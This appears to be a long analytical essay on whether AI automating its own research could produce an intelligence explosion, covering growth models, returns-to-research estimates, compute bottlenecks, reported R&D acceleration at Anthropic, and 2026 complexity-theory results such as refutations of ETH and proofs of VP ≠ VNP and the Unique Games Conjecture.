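Naam's figure of 70% doesn't follow from his assumption that building an AI of ability N takes N² units of work. Suppose a team of ability 1 builds an AI of ability 2, which takes 4 units. The AI works twice as fast as the team, so in the same time it does 8 units, enough to build a successor of ability √8, or about 2.8. That successor is 41% better than its designer. Naam's 70% is √2 divided by 2, which would be right if the team's whole effort had produced an AI no better than the team. Gwern adds that an AI could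 always copy itself, and the copy would be 100% as intelligent.

Naam's follow-up essay has a better argument. A reader worked out how intelligence would grow over many generations and found that it levelled off under almost any assumption except that difficulty rises in simple proportion to intelligence. In the example above, the next abilities are 3.4, 3.7 and 3.8, and the series levels off without passing 4.

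Gwern replies that this assumes fixed resources, but an AI that gets less from each unit of computing can look for more units. The calculation also assumes that every generation starts from nothing, whereas real researchers build on earlier work. If each generation does the same, going from an ability of 10 to 11 takes 121 − 100, or 21 units of work, which an AI of ability 10 finishes in 2.1 units of time. Going from 100 to 101 takes 201 units of work, which an AI of ability 100 finishes in 2.01 units of time. Each further step takes about as long as the last, so ability grows linearly without a ceiling. In the equation, this is k = 0. More generally, if the total work needed for ability A grows as A^d, then k = 2 − d. Naam is right that there would be no explosion with d = 2, but wrong that growth would have to stop.

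Felten reaches nearly the same result from chess. Over more than 30 years, the computing power and algorithms behind chess programs improved exponentially, while their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in almost a straight line. If designing machines is like this, he argues, the speed of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then grow roughly as T log T, where T is time. Going from T = 1,000 to T = 2,000 would multiply it by about 2.2, only slightly more than the doubling that linear growth would produce. Felten says nobody can know whether machine design is like chess, but he finds the similarity very plausible.

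Thorstad cites the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponentially more computing brought at best linear gains. But as with Epoch's index, the shape of the chess trend depends on the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in Elo would be an exponential curve in odds. Neither scale measures how much faster a better AI would do AI research.

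Matt Mahoney raised a mathematical objection that doesn't depend on any choice of scale. He proved that in a series of programs, each written by the one before, the Kolmogorov complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This is because anyone who has the first program and the number n can run the series to recover the nth program, and writing down n takes only about log n digits. Yampolskiy concludes that such a series could gain very little knowledge. But ability can grow a lot without much growth in complexity. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine what perfect play is. A program that starts with only those rules can go from random moves to beating any grandmaster by practising against itself. AI companies also feed their systems new data and experimental results, so Mahoney's series, which gets no outside information, doesn't describe those systems.

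### What economists have measured

Economists approach the same question by studying past research. If the number of chips is fixed and better software halves the computing each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so research effort doubles. Whether growth continues depends on how much further this extra effort improves the software. The returns ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, writes it as r = λ/β, where λ accounts for researchers getting in one another's way and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

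If researchers don't get in one another's way, r translates directly into the growth equation, with k = 2 − 1/r.

| r | k | Time for each doubling of total effort, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | 1 | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.87 times as long |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | 0.54 times as long |

Naam's square law corresponds to an r of 0.5, but the published estimates for software are higher. Ho and Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). If the first doubling of effort takes a year, the formula reaches infinity after about eight years with r = 1.2, but after little more than two years with r = 1.9.

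Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had earlier found that returns might be high enough for hyperbolic growth in software, but that the evidence wasn't conclusive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls their study the most detailed up to then. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the same ratio to analyse a "software-only" explosion, in which AI improves quickly even if nobody adds more chips.

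These estimates help address Thorstad's main objection, that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and only a huge increase in labour and spending kept Moore's law going.

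But an explosion can happen even as ideas get harder to find, provided each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of ability. In Thorstad's own semiconductor figures, effort rose eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Chip capacity doubled about every two years over the same 43 years, which is more than 21 doublings. That makes r about 5, in a field he presents as a prime example of diminishing returns. Chips didn't explode, because better chips didn't do the research that produced the next ones, whereas AI might do the research that produces better AI.

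Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long this could last. An explosion needs r to stay above 1 while ability grows by several factors of ten, and nobody has data from those levels. Researchers will presumably use up the best software ideas at some point, and r would then fall. He also says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and a few estimates from three subfields, based on simplified models, don't meet that standard. But the estimates do make a shorter burst of acceleration hard to dismiss.

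### Bottlenecks

The steps that don't speed up limit how fast a self-improvement loop can run. Thorstad calculates that if nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Some steps in designing chips and software are NP-hard, and building a factory takes years however clever the designers are.

The reply is that a more capable AI can take over part of the last tenth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of progress separately. Efficiency gains make AI cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. Capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share falls from a tenth to a twentieth, the limit on the speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 times, and at a hundredth it is 100 times. Whether the loop continues then depends on how quickly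 the share shrinks.

François Chollet made the broadest version of the objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, and the tools and knowledge of a civilisation. He concluded that a better brain alone achieves little, so a machine couldn't make itself vastly more able just by redesigning its own mind. He added that science as a whole is already a system that improves itself, and that it seems to advance at a steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

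Chollet is right that a mind by itself isn't what improves. But nobody building AI today proposes to isolate it with only its own source code. AI researchers work inside companies with colleagues, data and many thousands of chips, and they can improve some of these surroundings too. His objection therefore depends on which of these surroundings are scarce.

#### Computing power for experiments

Computing power is the resource most likely to run short. AI research relies largely on experiments, and a million extra researchers would help little if they had to wait for the same chips.

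Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers and chips can replace each other. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, a company that lacks chips can largely make up for it with more thinking, for example by choosing its experiments better. When σ is near zero, extra researchers help little without more chips, just as a hundred extra drivers don't help a firm with ten cars.

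The two estimates point in opposite directions. In the baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so computing would not stop the loop. The alternative model takes into account that useful experiments may have to grow with the largest AI systems. Suppose a company's computing power grows tenfold while the experiments it needs also become ten times as large. The company can then run only as many experiments as before, although the baseline model would treat its capacity for experiments as ten times larger. In the alternative model, the estimate of σ is close to zero.

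The dispute depends on whether results from small experiments carry over to large models. If they usually do, many small trials can replace a few large ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on computing mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. The estimates of r don't settle the question, because in the basic model behind them, all progress comes from thinking and none from experiments.

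### Acceleration at Anthropic

Some direct evidence for the argument appeared in 2026. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon chart, examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

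METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that figure is right, Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and progressed twice as fast with it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Anthropic's staff report much higher numbers for themselves. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Even if the staff are right, the two figures can both be true. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 45%, the work as a whole gets done only about twice as fast.

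Other figures fit with a speed-up of this size. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a note giving his own opinion, not METR's, calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa (2026) stresses that eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

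#### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post that quotes the report at length, says that METR submitted about 100 pages based on internal metrics and some 15 interviews. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a road map" for going faster. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

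Readers can therefore see the headline estimate but little of the argument for its cause. The cuts matter even more for bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold up progress in the next 12 months. This judgement bears most directly on whether the loop can continue, but METR says it isn't confident in it, because its understanding changed several times as more data arrived.

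#### Whether the loop has started

The growth equation predicts a doubled pace when k is above 1. A steady climb on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index means the odds of success are growing exponentially, so a steepening climb means they are growing faster than exponentially. The newsletter post says that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

However, a single speed-up would look the same so far. If AI took over half of a company's research and did it instantly, progress would double in speed once and then continue at the new pace. To tell a single speed-up from feedback, researchers would need to see the pace rise again as the models improve, without a matching increase in chips or staff. The best models' scores had also begun rising faster once before, which Epoch AI links to the arrival of reasoning models. A change of method like that can explain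 a faster rise without any feedback. METR says its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also says automating more of the research could make progress faster still.

In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

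### Choosing which experiments to run

If computing power for experiments is scarce, a researcher who learns more from each experiment relieves the shortage. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill with eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip, and only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI, the same one for everybody, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

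A participant who needs 20 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40 gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, got 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.4. Putting it in charge of experiments like these was worth as much as a chip 2.3 times as fast. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since, a rate of sixteen-fold growth per year.

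The models' final scores relative to the experts, regardless of the computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. So the models have lately become much quicker at reaching results that an expert could reach, while their final results have kept improving at the old pace. A self-improvement loop would benefit from both, but reaching known kinds of results faster can't replace new ideas indefinitely.

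Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. Most tuned a standard recipe or combined published methods, and some changed a method substantially. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs found no new components either. But the human experts' submissions also had none, so the tasks may not require invention, or 40 hours on one chip may be too little for it.

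The tasks are also tidier than research at an AI company, because every experiment gets a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The human experts still had the score, which put the models at a disadvantage. Claude Fable 5.1 also made the mistake of rarely repeating an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. The best experts measured how much results vary between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

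Jaffe and Sherburn then put their three-month doubling time into a published forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The model's probability that better choice of experiments alone could produce runaway growth rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at choosing experiments improves as fast in the largest AI projects as it does on one chip, and that the trend continues even if further gains require ideas that nobody has published.

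## What complexity theory has proved and what it still assumes

However fast AI research becomes, it can't find a method that doesn't exist, but it is hard to tell whether a method doesn't exist or just hasn't been found. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose somebody at Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but Keith Adams's argument that hardness would limit a superintelligence holds only if no such method exists. Theorists have proved that some problems are hard in this sense and assumed that many more are. In October 2026, several of those assumptions turned out to be false.

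### Problems that no fast program can solve

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem. Roughly, it states that computers can always solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n², and some can be solved in exponential but not polynomial time.

The proof constructs a problem that no fast program can solve. Each instance is the text of a program, n symbols long, and the problem is to decide whether that program, given its own text as input, will fail to output yes within 2ⁿ steps. Running the program for 2ⁿ steps gives the answer, so the problem is in EXP.

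Suppose a program named Quick answers this question correctly for every program, in polynomial time. Quick is then run on its own text. If it answers yes, it has answered yes within the limit, so the right answer was no. If it answers no, it has failed to answer yes, so the right answer was yes. Quick is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

This works only if Quick finishes within 2ⁿ steps on its own text. If Quick took n¹⁰⁰ steps and its text had 500 symbols, it would exceed the limit. But its author could add meaningless comments until the text had 1,000 symbols, because 2ⁿ is larger than n¹⁰⁰ at that length. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with programs down the side and their texts along the top, the constructed problem reverses the answers on the diagonal.

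P is therefore smaller than EXP. Every problem in EXP reduces to chess on an n-by-n board, so a polynomial-time program for that game would put all of EXP into P, which the theorem rules out. So no ordinary computer program, however intelligent, can work out in polynomial time who wins from every position on boards of every size. The theorem also implies that in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, at least one class is smaller than the next, but it doesn't show which.

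### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The theorem doesn't settle how hard 3-SAT is, because 3-SAT is in NP and nobody has proved that NP is larger than P, so theorists worked from an assumption. The old bound of about 1.5ⁿ steps for 3-SAT can be written as 2^(0.585n), and each better algorithm lowers the number in front of n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that this number can't get arbitrarily close to zero. Formally, it states that for some constant c above 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. Refuting ETH would require showing that 3-SAT can be solved in 2^(cn) steps for every c above 0, though *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out that a different algorithm for each c would be enough.

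The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was useful because reductions extended it to other problems. One reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a flat map with about s² towns. If a program could find the shortest round trip of n towns on such a map in far fewer than 2^√n steps, it could solve 3-SAT in far fewer than 2^s steps, which ETH rules out. Algorithms that take roughly 2^√n steps on flat maps exist, so anyone who accepted ETH knew almost exactly how hard the map problem was. According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), hundreds of studies in computer science and biology rely on ETH.

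On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O stands for multiplication by some constant and the logarithms are to base 2. The algorithms work for clauses of any fixed length, and they count all the satisfying settings instead of just deciding whether there is one. OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for a slightly weaker bound.

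The exponent is a fraction of n that shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If the constant were 1, the fractions would be as follows.

| Number of variables n | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ | 75% |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 50% |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 31% |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 6% |

Whatever constant c somebody picks, the share eventually falls below it, and that is all a refutation needs.

The unusual square root comes from repeating the method. Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a set of tables that have to agree on the data they share. It rewrites the tests for agreement as a sum of positive and negative terms, each easy to calculate, then merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure. Each level of repetition squares the number of tables and divides the exponent, per bit of shared data, by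 √2. After ten levels, the logarithm of the number of tables is 1,024 times as large, and the exponent has been divided by 32, the square root of 1,024.

The new algorithms also refute a stronger hypothesis, SETH, which states that as the permitted clause length increases, the time needed approaches 2ⁿ, the time it takes to try every setting. The algorithms are faster than this for every fixed clause length. SETH also implies ETH, so refuting ETH was enough to refute SETH. A related hypothesis about formulas with clauses of unlimited length is still open.

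#### Why P versus NP is untouched

For 3-SAT with a million variables, the new formula gives 2 to the power of about 970,000 steps, even if the constant is 1. A polynomial-time algorithm would need a far smaller exponent. For example, n³ steps would be about 2⁶⁰. The formula refutes the claim that 3-SAT takes fully exponential time, but the running time it gives still grows much faster than any polynomial.

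#### Why nothing changes in practice yet

Majdoddin calculated how large a formula must be before the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier methods. For general 3-SAT, the estimate is about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, after improvements lowered it from 2^(2.2 trillion). Writing out the smaller number would take about 2.6 billion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. The main version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting for any formula with fewer than 2^(10.9 billion) variables.

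Majdoddin proved that, at least when only the main term of the running time counts, no algorithm that merges tables in the same grid-like way can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A usable method would therefore need a new idea, not just better constants.

The programs that people use for satisfiability work differently from the new algorithm. They guess values for some variables, and whenever the guesses lead to a contradiction, they add a clause that prevents the same mistake. Fortnow predicts on the blog Computational Complexity that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat them. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted ETH for years, told AFP that the result could allow much more efficient computing in many situations. Impagliazzo expects almost nobody outside the field to see immediate consequences.

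### What "NP-hard" still tells us

An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, but it may still take less than exponential time, contrary to what people often say. Finding the shortest round trip on the flat map was already an example before October, because it is NP-hard and takes only about 2^√n steps. 3-SAT is now another example.

The faster running time also applies to some other problems that have a sufficiently compact translation into 3-SAT. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several, including Vertex Cover, which asks for the smallest set of junctions where cameras could watch every street from at least one end. The paper reports no known translation of this kind for several problems whose chosen points must form one connected network. The natural way to describe the connections takes about n log n variables instead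 of n. Putting n log n into the new running-time formula gives an exponent larger than n, so the gain disappears.

The general round-trip problem, where distances can be anything, gains nothing either, and its best known algorithm still takes about 2ⁿ steps for n towns. Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, also gains nothing, and its best known algorithm takes about 2^(n/2) steps.

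Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, found that for every problem in NP, if a simple machine can check a certificate in t steps, a computer can search for one in time subexponential in t. But t can be much larger than the number of items in the problem. The distances between n towns fill a table with about n² entries, and a checker that has to pass over the whole table needs at least that many steps. Time subexponential in n² can still be far more than 2ⁿ.

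The exact claim therefore depends on the problem:

| Problem | Polynomial-time algorithm | Does it need exponential time? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess on an n-by-n board | impossible | at least 2^(n^c) for some c above 0 |
| Subset Sum with n numbers | impossible if P ≠ NP | open |
| Round trip of n towns, any distances | impossible if P ≠ NP | open |
| 3-SAT with n variables | impossible if P ≠ NP | no |
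| Vertex Cover with n junctions | impossible if P ≠ NP | no |
| Round trip of n towns on a flat map | impossible if P ≠ NP | no |

#### A weaker replacement

Most results that relied on ETH need only small changes if a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, holds. Stearns, who helped prove the time hierarchy theorem, and Harry Hunt proposed it in 1990. Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^c for every such c. Under this hypothesis, the round trip on a flat map still needs more than 2^(n^0.49) steps, where ETH gave about 2^(n^0.5). The bounds are less precise because the hypothesis is too weak to distinguish an exponent of n from one of n log n or n / log n.

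No one has proved the replacement, and *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists disagree about whether it is even reasonable. Majdoddin offers some support by proving that one restricted family of algorithms similar to Anthropic's can't refute it, but the proof doesn't cover other kinds of algorithm.

Two other assumptions failed in the same month as ETH. On 5 October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published two algorithms whose crucial idea came from an Anthropic model. The first solves 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, in n^1.9992 steps. Theorists had conjectured that it takes essentially n² steps. For a million numbers, ignoring constants, the new algorithm does about 1% less work. The second finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points in n^2.9995 steps, rather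 than the conjectured n³.

Gasarch had believed both conjectures, as well as ETH and the Unique Games Conjecture, and only the last survived. The three failures were narrow, so they matter a great deal to arguments that needed the exact bound but hardly at all to those that only needed the problem to take a lot of computation. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that lower bounds proved without any hypothesis have become more important.

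### Conjectures that became theorems

#### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, along with a Lean version. Subhash Khot had proposed the conjecture, and Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it since about 2009. In a talk abstract published by Aaronson (2026), Moshkovitz states it in terms of equations such as x − y = 3 in clock arithmetic, where the numbers return to 0 after reaching some limit.

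If all the equations can hold at once, solving them is easy. You choose any value for one variable, and each equation then forces the value of the next. But if only 99% can hold together, a single bad equation can make the values that follow wrong, and nothing marks it as bad. The theorem states that finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations is then NP-hard, provided the arithmetic is modulo a large enough number.

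Many optimisation problems stay NP-hard even when a nearly optimal answer is enough. Aaronson explains that for a range of these problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, one of the main tools for finding approximate solutions.

#### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs, both with Lean versions, of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof has passed three independently written proof checkers.

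The conjecture compares two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas have more terms for larger tables, reaching about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a table with 20 rows. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes about n³ steps for a table with n rows. The permanent has no minus signs, so the shortcut doesn't work for it. If each row represents a worker and each column a job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

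VP is, roughly, the class of formulas computable with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent, and the proofs show that the permanent isn't in VP. Anthropic's lower bound is 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, which equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)). This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but it grows far more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known methods for the permanent take. The permanent therefore has no polynomial-time method that uses only additions and multiplications, but whether it needs exponential time is still open.

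Fortnow calls this the most important result of the year in computational complexity, but he also explains on the blog Computational Complexity why it doesn't imply P ≠ NP. Real computers can do more with numbers than add and multiply them. For example, they can inspect individual digits. Questions about algebraic formulas can also be much easier than the same questions about logical ones. You can find out whether an algebraic formula ever gives anything but zero by trying random numbers, whereas finding out whether a logical formula is ever true is satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

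#### The cost of multiplying matrices

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps by the school method. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.807 in 1969, and decades of further work had lowered it to about 2.371 by August 2026. In October OpenAI reached 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November it published a proof that no lower exponent is possible. Any method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 1,000 rows, that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the school method.

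Theorists now know the exact exponent without relying on any unproved assumption. But like VP ≠ VNP, the result covers only arithmetic operations. Gasarch notes that the result doesn't rule out a faster method that works on individual bits.

#### L = BPL

The October release also included a proof that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size. BPL is the same, except that the program may toss coins and has a small chance of error.

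Coin tosses look useful when memory is this small. Someone exploring a million junctions joined by two-way streets needs only about 20 bits to remember the current one. If they choose streets at random for long enough, they will almost certainly visit every reachable junction without a map. L = BPL means that a method without coin tosses can always solve the same problems with a similar amount of memory.

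The corresponding claim about time, P = BPP, is that any problem solvable in polynomial time with coin tosses can also be solved in polynomial time without them. Aaronson lists it among the results missing from the October release. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no program without coin tosses can solve n-by-n chess in polynomial time. Almost everyone expects the same of programs with coin tosses, and P = BPP would imply it, but nobody has proved either.

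### Whether P equals NP

The diagonal argument that separates P from EXP can't by itself separate P from NP. The argument only involves running programs and reversing their answers, so it would still work if every program could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of some fixed kind. But P equals NP with some oracles and not with others, so an argument that works the same way with every oracle can't settle whether P equals NP.

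#### The evidence that they differ

Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing P ≠ NP about two years before ETH was refuted, and published them on 1 November 2026. One reason is that many people have looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, even though an algorithm for any one of these tens of thousands of problems would prove P = NP. But Gasarch gave the same reason for believing ETH and the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest routes. Now that those three have been refuted, failed searches are weaker evidence.

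His other reason, that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would solve everything in NP, has held up better. None of the three failed conjectures had that kind of support, and Gasarch said at the time that he wished they did. Fortnow's reason is similar. If P equalled NP, one algorithm could quickly solve every NP search problem, even those with almost no structure to exploit, and he finds that hard to believe.

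The Unique Games Conjecture provides a different kind of evidence that P does not equal NP. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. A polynomial-time algorithm based on semidefinite programming always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. If P equalled NP, polynomial-time algorithms could reach 100%, and it would be a strange coincidence that the best known algorithm's guarantee exactly matches the limit derived from the conjecture.

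#### How near an answer is

Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he doesn't expect a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". Such a proof must show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he thinks nobody understands computation well enough to do that. He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon.

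Aaronson has become much more optimistic about a proof of P ≠ NP. In early October he took some comfort that OpenAI's results did not include one, "surely not for lack of trying". After the November proofs, according to Root.cz, he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof might not be far off. Root.cz also stresses that many of the new results share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions.

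They disagree mainly about whether methods that work for arithmetic will also work for computation in general. Fortnow sees no sign in the proof of VP ≠ VNP that they will. He may be right, but predictions that proofs are far away have a poor recent record. In 2022 Fortnow thought computers were a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and he admits he never imagined that they would be finding the proofs within five years.

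Williams thinks computer scientists should now give more weight to P = NP, according to *Another AI Breakthrough*, a newsletter post by Twyman that draws largely on an explanation by Claude. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still thinks P = NP is unlikely, according to the same post. Some shift toward Williams's view is reasonable, since a widely held belief about 3-SAT has just turned out to be false, but the shift should be small. For a million variables, the new algorithms barely lower the exponent, and P = NP would require it to fall to something like 60.

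#### Why P = NP might not help

A proof that P equals NP might give an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, or one with a constant factor so large that nobody could ever run it. The 3-SAT algorithms from October show how far a theorem about running time can be from a useful program.

A proof might also show that a fast algorithm exists without revealing what it is. In 1973 Levin had already described a procedure that works without knowing the algorithm, at least for instances that have a solution. It runs every possible program in turn, giving shorter ones more time, and checks each output until one is a correct solution. If some program solves satisfiability in polynomial time, this procedure also solves those instances in polynomial time. But it can be slower than that program by a factor that doubles with each bit of the program's length. For a program of 1,000 bits, which is short by ordinary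 standards, the factor is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

A proof that P ≠ NP might matter just as little to users. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, satisfiability programs and neural networks can still work well on the instances people care about. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), he argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people hoped to get from P = NP, while encryption remains secure. By November he was running out of real-world problems, other than breaking codes, that would still require P = NP.

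## How hard planning, inference and learning are

An agent has to plan, act without seeing everything that matters, work out causes from evidence and learn from examples. These problems rarely come as logical formulas, but complexity theorists have classified them too, and in their general forms nearly all of them are at least NP-hard.

### Planning

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses a very simple kind of planning. A list of true-or-false conditions, such as "the door is open", describes the world. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the conditions it makes true or false. Nothing is hidden and nothing happens by chance. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from the starting state to the goal.

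Plans can be exponentially long. Suppose a lock has a row of switches that are all off, and it opens when they are all on. The agent can turn on a switch only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off again. With three switches, the row goes from 000 to 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, so opening the lock takes seven moves. Twenty switches take 1,048,575 moves. No agent can carry out such plans in polynomial time, even if P equals NP.

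Bylander proved that just deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A program can do it with little memory, though with an astronomical running time, by repeatedly cutting the plan in half. To check whether 1,024 steps are enough to get from one state to another, it tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks whether 512 steps are enough for each half. It checks each half the same way, with 256 steps, then 128, and so on. It stores only one halfway state per level, so a problem with 50 true-or-false conditions needs about 50 levels of 50 bits, or 2,500 bits plus some bookkeeping.

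Planning is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, because any program that uses a polynomial amount of memory can be written as a planning problem. The conditions record what each memory cell contains and which step the program has reached. Each action carries out one step, and the goal is for the program to answer yes.

This limit also assumes that P differs from PSPACE, which nobody has proved. That assumption is safer than P ≠ NP, because PSPACE contains NP. If P ≠ NP, then P also differs from PSPACE, and planning could still be hard even if P equalled NP.

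Planning can be hard even when the actions are simple. It remains PSPACE-complete when every action has only two preconditions and two effects. With one precondition and one effect, it is NP-hard, but *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes its NP-completeness as an open question. If actions can only make conditions true, never false, no plan needs more steps than there are conditions, and the problem is NP-complete.

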